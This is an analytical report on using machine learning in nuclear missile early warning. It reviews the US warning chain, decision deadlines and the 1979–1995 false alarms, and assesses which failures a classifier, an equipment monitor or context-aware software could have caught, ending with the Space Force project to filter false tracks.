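# AI in nuclear early warning: false alarms removed and failures added

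## How nuclear missile warning works and where AI enters it

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack while the missiles are in flight and telling a country's leaders in time for them to act. The United States and Russia have run early warning systems since the Cold War, and China has been building one. All three use infrared satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and large radars to track the rockets once they climb into view. Crews in command posts assess the sensor data and report their conclusions up the chain of command. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to receive warnings and direct nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that American NC3 contains more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems.

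Warning systems have produced false alarms from the start. In 1960 a radar in Greenland raised one after picking up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive. No false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch. Armed forces now hope that machine learning (software that learns rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote) will filter out more false alarms, combine sensor data better and give leaders a clearer account of what is happening. But it could also dismiss a real attack or make a false alarm more convincing. Whether it does more good or harm depends a good deal on where it sits in the warning chain and who checks its output.

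### From the plume to the president

The fullest public accounts of the US missile warning system date from the early 1980s, after a run of false alerts at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described the system step by step. Marsh's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), then gave a time in minutes for each step. The hardware has changed since, but missiles are no faster, and Saltini and colleagues recently described much the same order of events.

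Within 30 seconds of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) leaving a silo in Russia, a satellite's signal produces a "quick look" report of a possible launch, according to Marsh's timings. A fuller report follows over the next minute and a half, with the probable launch point and heading. The system compares the infrared signature with those of earlier launches, and if several satellites detect the same plume, software tries to merge their reports into one. The result is a track, which is a string of detections that the software follows as one moving object.

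A crew then checks the track, because the sensors also pick up heat and light from sources other than rockets. Operators have used the older American warning satellites to detect forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to Albon (2026) in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, and Marsh mentions reflected sunlight as another source. In the 1980s, staff at NORAD's complex inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, called the sensor sites to ask whether their displays agreed. Other teams checked the track against a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects already in space, against solar activity and against intelligence, which often included notice of a scheduled missile test.

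A radar cannot confirm anything until the missile rises into its field of view, which takes another three to seven minutes by Marsh's timings. The radar detects an echo from the body of the missile, whereas the satellite detected only the heat of the exhaust. Specialists use the term *dual phenomenology* for confirming an attack with two types of sensor that rely on different physics. It works because one natural cause will seldom fool both. Sunlight on a cloud can fool a satellite but returns no radar echo. A radar can mistake an old rocket body falling out of orbit for an incoming missile, but there is no launch plume for a satellite to detect. NORAD's commander then gave the president an assessment of either high or low confidence, and Marsh ties high confidence to confirmation by more than one type of sensor.

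It is a little unclear how strictly the two-sensor rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine by a serving Air Force officer, describes an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines because of one faulty display. The rule seems to govern what NORAD will vouch for, but probably not the first precautions.

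### Flight times, and why they become a deadline

Hart and Goldwater gave an ICBM about 30 minutes between launch and impact. Marsh gave 25 to 30, and only 9 to 12 for a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), which starts much closer to its target. Her time lines subtract the steps of the chain from the longer flight time in each case:

| Step (minutes) | ICBM, 30-minute flight | SLBM, 12-minute flight |
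|---|---|---|
| Launch to initial satellite report | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation of the report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait for radar | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| NORAD commander's assessment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left for the president | 17–21 | 0–3 |
| Carrying out a launch order | 3 | 3 |

A zero in the last column means that the assessment arrives too late for an order to get missiles out of their silos. Marsh also tried allowing six minutes to carry out the order, which leaves the president 14 to 18 minutes against an ICBM and none against an SLBM. She offered the flight times as reasonable values for discussion and assumed that communications survive and the computers work.

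These minutes are a deadline only if a country wants the option to *launch on warning*, which means retaliating after it detects an attack but before warheads land. Missiles in silos are at known locations, so an accurate attack may destroy them before they can be used, and they cannot be recalled once launched. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back, and submarines at sea are hard to find. A leader who wants to keep the option of launching on warning has to decide before the last row of the table begins, using whatever evidence has arrived by then. A leader who is willing to absorb the strike and retaliate with submarines can wait for nuclear explosions, which no sensor fault can imitate for long.

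Writers have used "launch on warning" loosely. Marsh found it used in one paper to mean launching whenever officers could not rule out a threat, and in another as a synonym for "launch under attack", a launch on reliable evidence. She concluded that accidental nuclear war is not very probable under launch under attack and significantly more likely under launch on warning. That conclusion depends heavily on how much evidence each term requires.

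Because the decision has a deadline, each minute spent checking a warning leaves the president one minute less to decide. Faster software can recover only some of that time, because the longest step before the president's decision lasts until the missile rises into a radar's view.

### The ladder of conferences

Around 1980, four command posts received the warning data: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which then ran the bombers and ICBMs), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, their staffs conferred by a fixed procedure.

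The lowest level was the *missile display conference*, which connected the duty officers and could be called by any of them. If NORAD's commander judged a threat possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces, such as preparing bombers for take-off. The highest level was the *missile attack conference*, which would bring in the president. Nobody had ever convened one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported in 1980, or by the time Marsh wrote in 1985.

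Hart and Goldwater reported that between January 1979 and the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, another 147 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, and four threat assessment conferences. People settled nearly every case at the first level, with help from computers but without a machine-learning classifier.

### What people mean by a false alarm

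The United States had 147, four or no false alarms in those eighteen months, depending on what counts as one. Sennott and Crissey, whose model of accidental war Marsh reviews, counted every display conference that evaluated a possible threat. Marsh followed NORAD and counted only displays that showed missiles heading for defended territory when there were none, which gave her six for 1978 to 1980. Elsewhere in her thesis, "false alarm" means a natural phenomenon that an operator has recognised and dismissed. A reader concerned about nuclear war may count only alarms that ended in a launch, and there were none.

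A *false track* is a sensor detection that software follows as a possible missile when there is no missile. Operators dismiss nearly all false tracks. A *false warning* is a mistaken indication of attack that gets past the sensor crew and reaches national command centres. A *mistaken launch* is a nuclear launch that a leader orders because they believe a false warning.

Only one of the four threat assessment conferences began with a false track, which came from a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Two began inside NORAD's own computers and communications equipment, with no sensor detection. The fourth followed a real Soviet training launch whose projected path looked unusual, so the sensors had correctly reported a missile. Software that removed every false track would still have left the other three conferences. A fall in false tracks is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that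 the risk of a mistaken launch has fallen.

### Two errors and a threshold

A *classifier* is software that sorts a detection into categories, here missile or not missile. It usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold. If something harmless scores above the threshold, the result is a *false positive*. If a real launch scores below it and the system fails to report the launch, the result is a *missed attack*, which statisticians call a false negative. (Marsh calls the missed attack a Type I error and the false positive a Type II error, the reverse of the usual convention, so the plain names are safer.)

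With a low threshold, the system catches faint or unusual launches but also picks up many fires and reflections. Raising the threshold reduces these false detections but makes the system more likely to fail to report a real missile. Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem and said crews had so many harmless detections to evaluate because the system had to be sensitive.

Marsh went further and argued that nobody can lower one error without raising the other, which is true when the sensor and classifier are fixed and only the threshold can be adjusted. A better classifier separates the scores of missiles from the scores of everything else, so both errors can fall. Much of the case for machine learning at this point in the chain rests on that possibility. But operators can only count the false positives, which they see every day, because there have been no attacks to miss.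 A classifier that simply has a higher threshold can therefore look like a better one.

The *base rate*, how often the event sought occurs among all the cases examined, matters just as much. Write *b* for the base rate of missiles among detections, *h* for the share of missiles that the classifier catches and *f* for the share of harmless detections that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged detection is a missile is then

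*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For illustration, suppose satellites make a million detections, of which ten are missiles, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags one harmless detection in a thousand. It would flag about ten missiles and about a thousand other things, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be right. Cutting the false positives tenfold would be a large relief for the crew, but still only about one flag in eleven would be right.

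The president needs to know whether a detected launch is an attack. Tests and space launches are real launches too, and every missile the system has ever reported correctly has been something other than a nuclear attack on the United States. Even a classifier that never confused a fire with a rocket would leave open whether a launch was an attack.

### The sensors in service

The satellites of Hart and Goldwater's day are no longer in service. Albon reports that the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a constellation that the United States began launching in 1970, went into a graveyard orbit in September 2026. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, now does most of the satellite-based warning. Saltini and colleagues write about the next generation, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, as though it were already operating, but Albon, writing later, reports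 that the Space Force was still preparing to field its next-generation architecture in October 2026.

The newest ground-based addition is the Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear Space Force Station, Alaska. The U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) reports that its Combat Forces Command accepted the radar for operations on 4 December 2025. The radar specialises in distinguishing lethal objects, such as warheads, from non-lethal ones, such as the debris around them. It supplies data for missile warning and for the system that aims American interceptors. Contract operators run it remotely from Beale in California and from Cheyenne Mountain. The announcement credits proven missile-defence algorithms and does not mention machine learning. At the time, Mission Delta 4, the unit responsible, supported three constellations of infrared satellites, presumably including the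 Defense Support Program, and two types of ground radar.

Much less is public about Russia and China than about the United States. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's NC3 as a vast network designed in the Cold War, comparable to the American one in scale and also under a single decision-maker. Marsh records that the Soviet Union often hinted at launching on warning. China's NC3, Saltini and colleagues write, is much simpler and isn't burdened by old hardware, so it can adopt new technology quickly. This report discusses how China confirms a warning with the evidence on combining satellites and radar. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues judge that all three countries will probably explore nuclear uses of AI as they modernise their forces.

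### Where AI can enter

Missile warning has used automation for decades. In 1980, satellites supplied signatures for comparison with a collection of earlier ones, and by 1985 the Pave Paws coastal radars detected objects and started tracks automatically. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls the existing systems semi-automated and suggests that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. These three tasks correspond quite well to three places in the warning chain.

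The earliest point where AI could enter is the classification of detections at the ground station, before or alongside the crew's first look. A learned model would replace or supplement the comparison with known signatures. The Space Force has a project of this kind for false tracks. Because the model's output is a score on one detection, engineers can measure much of its performance against recorded data, and the radar, the crew and the conferences still have a chance to catch a false positive. But if the model throws out a real launch, the later steps may have nothing from the satellite to work on.

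A later stage is *sensor fusion*, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening. It is needed because, as Marsh describes, the display can show two missiles when a satellite and a radar place the same launch at different points, and four or five missiles can look like 30 when debris surrounds them. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to cut false positives and speed up confirmation. But dual phenomenology is also applied at this stage, and a crew that once compared two separate reports may receive a single merged one.

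The last place AI enters is the summary for decision-makers, where software condenses tracks, intelligence and the state of the forces into a picture for commanders and the president. Saltini and colleagues foresee systems that also recommend courses of action within moments. There is no simple accuracy score for testing these outputs, and few people stand between them and the decision. McDonnell and colleagues write that AI could raise nuclear risk by shortening decision time or lower it by giving leaders more time.

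US Strategic Command, which is now responsible for American nuclear forces, has asked for AI at all three places. Saltini and colleagues report that its 2025 statement to Congress was the first to include a separate section on NC3 and AI. In it, General Anthony Cotton, then commander, called AI central to modernising NC3 and listed its uses as data collection and processing, faster sharing of information with allies, and decision support. He added that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Richard Correll, has spoken in similar terms about AI that spots patterns leaders may have missed and about fusing space-based sensors with intelligence sources.

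These statements describe what the command wants and include no error rates. Much of NC3 is classified, so outsiders have to infer the rest. Saltini and colleagues say they inferred their list of likely uses from official documents and hints. Correll said US progress in integrating new technology was "not where we need to be yet".

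## What caused past false alarms, and which of them AI could have caught

Most public information about false warnings of nuclear attack comes from the United States, and much of it covers the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater investigated. During that time, a falling rocket body, a Soviet training launch and false data from NORAD's computers raised alarms. Software that sorts detections could have helped with only some of those alarms.

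### How many alarms there were

Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a 1981 article for the Harvard Crimson, gave totals for January 1979 to June 1980. She reported 3,703 routine missile display conferences, another 148 over possible attacks, and five threat assessment conferences. The totals already quoted from Hart and Goldwater are lower by one in the last two cases. By year, they break down like this:

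| | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Display conferences over possible threats | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The total of 148 is probably an addition error. Phillips's fifth threat assessment conference is the alarm of 6 June 1980, also listed in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum from the same day, places the event below that level. NORAD's chronology, preserved by the National Security Archive as *3/6 June False Indications*, records only a two-minute display conference. Four is therefore the better count of threat assessment conferences.

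It also fits the longer series in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which lists zero or two threat assessment conferences for each year from 1977 to 1983. The appendix also lists 43 to 255 display conferences a year, which must leave out the routine ones.

These counts miss most equipment faults. According to Hart and Goldwater, every routine conference followed either a sensor detecting something physical or a change in how the sensors were set up. NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only say that such errors happened perhaps two or three times a year.

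### Objects that looked like missiles

On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo, one of three on the West Coast, reported a rocket body about to fall out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that he listened to NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

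The rules required the duty officer to open another call, this one to Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

This is perhaps the strongest case for a better detection classifier, because the sensor's software put a track in the wrong category and falling space objects are common enough to supply training examples. Odom mentioned that another radar had reported one, also with high confidence, a few weeks before. But better orbital predictions might have helped as much. GAO found that NORAD's computers were too limited to run the high-accuracy tracking method on most objects in its space catalogue.

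The best-known Soviet false alarm also began with a sensor. On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system's satellites signalled that several missiles had been launched from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, checked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported this to the command centre above him, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Investigators later concluded that a satellite had detected sunlight reflected off cloud tops, according to a press account in the National Security Archive's collection.

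People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig agrees that such an alarm could have started the chain of decisions that led to retaliation, but he describes a long chain. Soviet leaders would have had to confer and agree to send a "preliminary command", which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

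A classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit cloud might have rejected the 1983 detection, though this is less certain than in the Mount Hebo case. The Soviet designers presumably knew about sunlight, yet their software still accepted a reflection as a launch. A learned classifier could fail in the same way if its training data contained nothing similar.

### Real launches that looked like attacks

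On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. For each missile, NORAD's computers calculated a *threat fan*, the area it could hit given its path so far. One fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) changed its readiness at 21:30. Two minutes later the threat assessment conference opened and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. The conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it.

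A detection classifier would have correctly labelled these objects as missiles. Better trajectory software might have narrowed the fan of possible impact points sooner, but nobody can know exactly how far a missile will go while its engine is still burning.

A similar false alarm in January 1995 seems to have gone further up the chain of command than any of the others. Russian radar detected a Norwegian rocket that scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Barrett and colleagues write that it at first resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. They treat the episode as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference at which Russia's leaders decided not to retaliate. They call only the initial indications serious, so further tracking presumably made the rocket look less like a Trident.

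Here too, the radar had correctly detected a rocket. Software would have had to distinguish a research rocket from a Trident missile within the first minutes of flight, and Russia had no recordings of a Trident attack to train it on.

### Missiles that no sensor had detected

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed about 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Engineers had been testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data got into the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion and says NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

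In response to the alarm, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Phillips writes that the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missile silos went on alert. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight to conclude that there was no attack. The radars and satellites had detected nothing, which exposed the error.

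Accounts differ on how convincing the display was. An official memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection states that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start.

Test data entered the system twice more within four months, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980 the computer at a Pave Paws radar misidentified a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, where staff recognised the mistake at once. It happened again the next day, during a test involving a warning satellite.

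The fault of June 1980 lay even further from the sensors. Investigators traced it to a 46-cent chip in a multiplexer, a device that packed NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines worked. They had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of missile counts, and the chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command centre's showed 9,000, but nobody called a conference.

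The next failure lasted longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents:

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
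| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |

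Three days later, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the false numbers came back and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. SAC could check the sensor data itself, because the satellites and the Pave Paws radars also fed its displays directly. Even so, the episode took more than half an hour to close. Hart and Goldwater say the late threat assessment conference was held to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this explanation far too generous.

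A detection classifier would not have helped on 9 November or 3 June, because there was no detection to reject. Software checking the sensors' output would have found nothing wrong.

GAO judged that NORAD could prevent both of these equipment failures. It warned that mistaken launch reports, like those involving the Mount Hebo radar in 1979 and the Kurile launches in 1980, could occur again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". If GAO was right, a better classifier would target the errors that are hardest to remove by ordinary engineering. But the two equipment failures put more American forces in motion than either of the mistaken launch reports did.

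### Checking the equipment

With hindsight, the six alarms compare roughly like this:

| Alarm | Better detection classifier | Monitor for faulty equipment | System that knows the political context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Hebo, 1979 | Probably catches it | No help | Some reason for doubt |
| Test data, 1979 | No help | Catches it by checking with the sensor sites | Some reason for doubt |
| Kurile launches, 1980 | No help | No help | Probably catches it |
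| Failed chip, 1980 | No help | Catches it | Some reason for doubt |
| Soviet satellite, 1983 | Possibly catches it | No help | Could make it worse |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Helps only if it can identify the type of rocket | No help | Probably catches it |

The simplest monitor for faulty equipment is a rule that compares the number of missiles in each outgoing message with the number the sensors have reported. NORAD added much of this checking after June 1980, without machine learning. New programs traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input. A new display let NORAD's staff see, for the first time, what they were sending to the other command posts. Engineers also gave the line-check message its own format, without missile counts.

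Another addition was a *cyclic redundancy check*. The sender calculates a number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way. The check detects a fault only if the sender calculates the number before the data reach the faulty part. If a multiplexer changed a zero to a two and then calculated the number, the corrupted message would still pass the check.

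The test data of November 1979 would have been harder to catch this way, because they entered NORAD's computers as input and the outgoing messages would have matched them. A monitor would have had to check with the radar and satellite stations that they had sent those reports, which is more or less what the crew did. NORAD responded by moving testing to a separate facility, at a cost of $16 million. It had requested a separate test computer before the accident, but the request failed for lack of funds.

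A monitor that uses machine learning could look for subtler signs. Engineers would train it on normal message traffic and have it flag anything that departed from the pattern, such as a count that jumps from 2 to 200. It would not need examples of past faults, which is just as well, since NORAD had not recorded them. Such a monitor might have picked up the six-second burst on 28 May and prompted a closer look at the multiplexer before the bomber crews had to run to their aircraft. (NORAD did begin an investigation after that burst, but had not found the fault by 3 June.)

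A monitor that treats everything unusual as a fault would also flag a real attack as a fault, because an attack would depart from normal traffic too. Engineers could add exercises to the training data to teach it what an attack looks like, but it might well then accept the data of 9 November, which came from a simulated attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* contrasts the recognisable attack pattern on the screens that day with the seemingly random numbers of June 1980. A monitor is safer if it checks whether independent sources agree, and simple rules can do much of this checking. Machine learning seems more promising for detecting hardware that is about to fail, though nobody appears to have published a trial on missile warning equipment.

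Monitors can also fail. The message that the chip corrupted in 1980 was itself a monitor, since NORAD sent it only to check the lines. Comparing command posts automatically would also have raised false alarms, because their computers differed. Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts did not process data identically, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, and about half of the differences remained five years later. Bowsher also said that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures but that false events "have not stopped".

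### Adding the political context

A system given the political context would weigh a warning against intelligence, diplomacy and the other side's usual behaviour. It would probably have done best with the Kurile launches, because launches from that site were, as Odom noted, "not unusual". It might also have helped in 1995, which Barrett and colleagues classify as a time of low tension. A list of announced launches would also be useful, as long as someone had entered the launch that triggered the warning.

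But September 1983 was a very tense time. The effect of tension is easiest to see in the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of attack after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a warning is during a real attack than when there is none. Suppose it is 100. If the odds of an attack were one in a million, the warning raises them to one in ten thousand, and a leader should still assume an error. If a crisis had already raised the odds to one in a hundred, the same warning makes an attack as likely as not. These invented numbers show how an accurate reading of a crisis can make a false warning more believable.

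Without AI, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, according to Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist quoted by Barrett and colleagues. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one and a single false alarm the other. Blair also wrote that NORAD considered treating an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it, a rule under which an ordinary equipment fault could count as evidence of attack.

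Petrov apparently reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. A programmer could write that as a rule, and it would cast doubt on both the 1983 alarm and the alarm over a single missile off Oregon. It would not have caught the false alarm of November 1979, which showed 1,400 missiles and looked like the attack everyone expected. It would also cast doubt on a warning of a real attack that began with a few missiles.

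### Gaps in the record

Even the American record has gaps and contradictions. A chip that writes twos does not explain the count of 9,000 missiles on 28 May, or the count of six on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff, wrote that Brzezinski got a 3 a.m. call reporting 250 missiles, then a second call reporting 2,200. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. Odom reported two missiles in the Kurile launches, while Hart and Goldwater reported four.

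Some of the evidence came out only recently. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced the publication of more Carter Library documents on the Mount Hebo alarm and other incidents. Censors had removed large parts of Brown's memoranda to Carter. Blair reported in the early 1990s that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts, but there is no public list of them like the one for 1979 and 1980.

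Podvig describes documentary evidence of Soviet accidents as "virtually nonexistent". Most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, although he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light. The fact that four of the six alarms here are American is therefore weak evidence of whose system failed more often.

The six alarms are also a poor sample for judging AI, because people remember alarms that moved forces or frightened officials. Nearly all the detections a classifier would process are ones that crews dismiss without calling anyone senior. A monitor would mostly detect brief faults of the kind NORAD did not record until 1980.

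## Filtering false missile tracks with machine learning

US Space Force crews look at thousands of possible missile events each month, and nearly all are false tracks. The Space Force has paid for machine-learning software to filter them out, which is probably the best-documented use of AI in missile warning. But the public evidence consists of only a few announcements and an interview, so outsiders have to estimate from a handful of numbers how much the software helps and how likely it is to discard a real launch.

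### From heat to a track

A warning satellite sends down infrared images in which a rocket is only a small bright spot. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 1,000 papers on finding such spots. By one definition it cites, a small target covers less than 9 by 9 pixels, and it has almost no shape or texture to recognise. Software therefore estimates the background from neighbouring pixels, or from earlier images of the same place, then subtracts it to find pixels that are brighter than expected.

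Random noise in the sensor also leaves bright pixels, so engineers set a threshold for detection. Under the *Neyman–Pearson criterion*, they choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and then detect as many targets as that rate allows. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), a preprint that models satellites of this kind, accepts one false alarm in a million. If the noise follows a bell curve, the threshold is then about 4.75 standard deviations. A million-pixel sensor would still produce roughly one false detection per image. Seen from geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, the modelled ICBM plume is far above the threshold, at 780,000 times the strength of the noise.

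Real heat and light cause more trouble than noise. Bouwmans and colleagues list scattered sunlight, the warmth of the atmosphere, reflections off water and the edges of clouds, which have no fixed shape. Subtracting the background can make the problem worse, because many subtraction methods exaggerate edges.

*An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (2021) gives unclassified examples of false detections from orbit. Software searched data from lightning sensors on two American weather satellites for bolides (very bright meteors), and people checked the candidates. Many of those they rejected came from the same few places. One cluster, over southern Nevada and western California, was probably sunlight glinting off the many solar power plants there. Two spots in the Pacific came from one group of faulty pixels, which showed up in two places because the satellite rotates 180 degrees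 twice a year.

The next step is to link detections in successive images into a track. This removes most random noise, which rarely reappears along a plausible path, but it is less effective against a source that persists. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) tested repeated looks in a simulation of satellites that search for fires. Its neural network misclassified small groups of islands as fires, once with 73 per cent confidence, as well as bright desert at night. Checks on later passes removed all but the brightest of the desert errors. A missile-warning crew can't wait for a later pass, but its satellites collect many images while a rocket's engine burns.

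### Scoring the track

A learned filter of the kind the Space Force wants works on whole tracks rather than single images. It first computes features of the track, such as the object's speed, acceleration and altitude. A brush fire stays in one place for hours and an airliner flies level, whereas an ICBM accelerates upwards for a few minutes until its engines burn out.

To build the filter, engineers take an archive of tracks that people have already marked as real or false, and a training program adjusts a weight for each feature until the real tracks score high and the false ones low. In the simplest version, the score is

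*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ)),

where the *x*s are the features and the *w*s the weights. The score lies between 0 and 1. More elaborate models let features interact, so that a low speed counts against a track at high altitude but not in the first seconds after lift-off. The public descriptions of the Space Force's filter do not name its type of model.

### What open research has measured

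The best recent measurements are for the earlier step of finding a target in a single image. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, retrained 14 learned detectors under the same conditions and tested them on three public datasets. They measured the share of real targets that each detector found and the share of all pixels that belonged to false objects. One of the stronger detectors, MSHNet, gave these results after training on a dataset called IRSTD1k:

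| Test images | Targets found | False pixels per million |
|---|---|---|
| IRSTD1k | 93.3% | 11.5 |
| SIRST | 95.4% | 11.9 |
| NUDT | 77.1% | 65.6 |

The images measured 256 by 256 pixels. If a false object typically covers ten pixels, MSHNet produced about one false object for every 13 images on IRSTD1k and one for every two or three images on NUDT. It did slightly better on SIRST than on the dataset it had trained on, probably because SIRST is easier and contains mostly sky.

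A detector can find most targets and still raise many false alarms. When Pang and colleagues trained another detector, SeRankDet, on NUDT and tested it on IRSTD1k, it found 94.3 per cent of the targets, but its false pixels rose from 32 to 678 per million. Across the detectors, background clutter caused more errors in locating targets than missed targets did.

These figures do not transfer to missile warning, so they cannot be used to estimate how many ICBMs American satellites would miss. The IRSTD1k images show sky, woods and buildings, whereas a warning satellite looks down on the Earth from orbit. Researchers in this field concentrate on dim targets, but an ICBM's plume is bright. The detectors also process one image at a time, so they cannot use a target's speed or acceleration. Bouwmans and colleagues leave tracking out of their survey and attribute the field's limited progress partly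 to the lack of a single large, realistic dataset. They also report that at least 70 per cent of the publications come from laboratories in China, so the United States is probably not the only country able to build such a filter.

### The Space Force project

*False Track Reduction using Machine Learning* won a 2022 competition for ideas at Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its satellites and ground systems. Anita McCorvey, who led the team maintaining the existing warning satellites and their software, proposed the project. Prize funding covered $3 million of the total $5.4 million budget, and Northrop Grumman developed the software. Sodders (2023) gives the fullest account in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*.

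Sodders reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The machine-learning filter analyses dozens of features of each track in real time. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event.

Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* gives the reduction as 70 per cent, calls the project a concept, and says the data came from the archives of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* links the 80 per cent figure to the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. The two percentages may come from different thresholds or tests, but nobody has publicly explained the difference.

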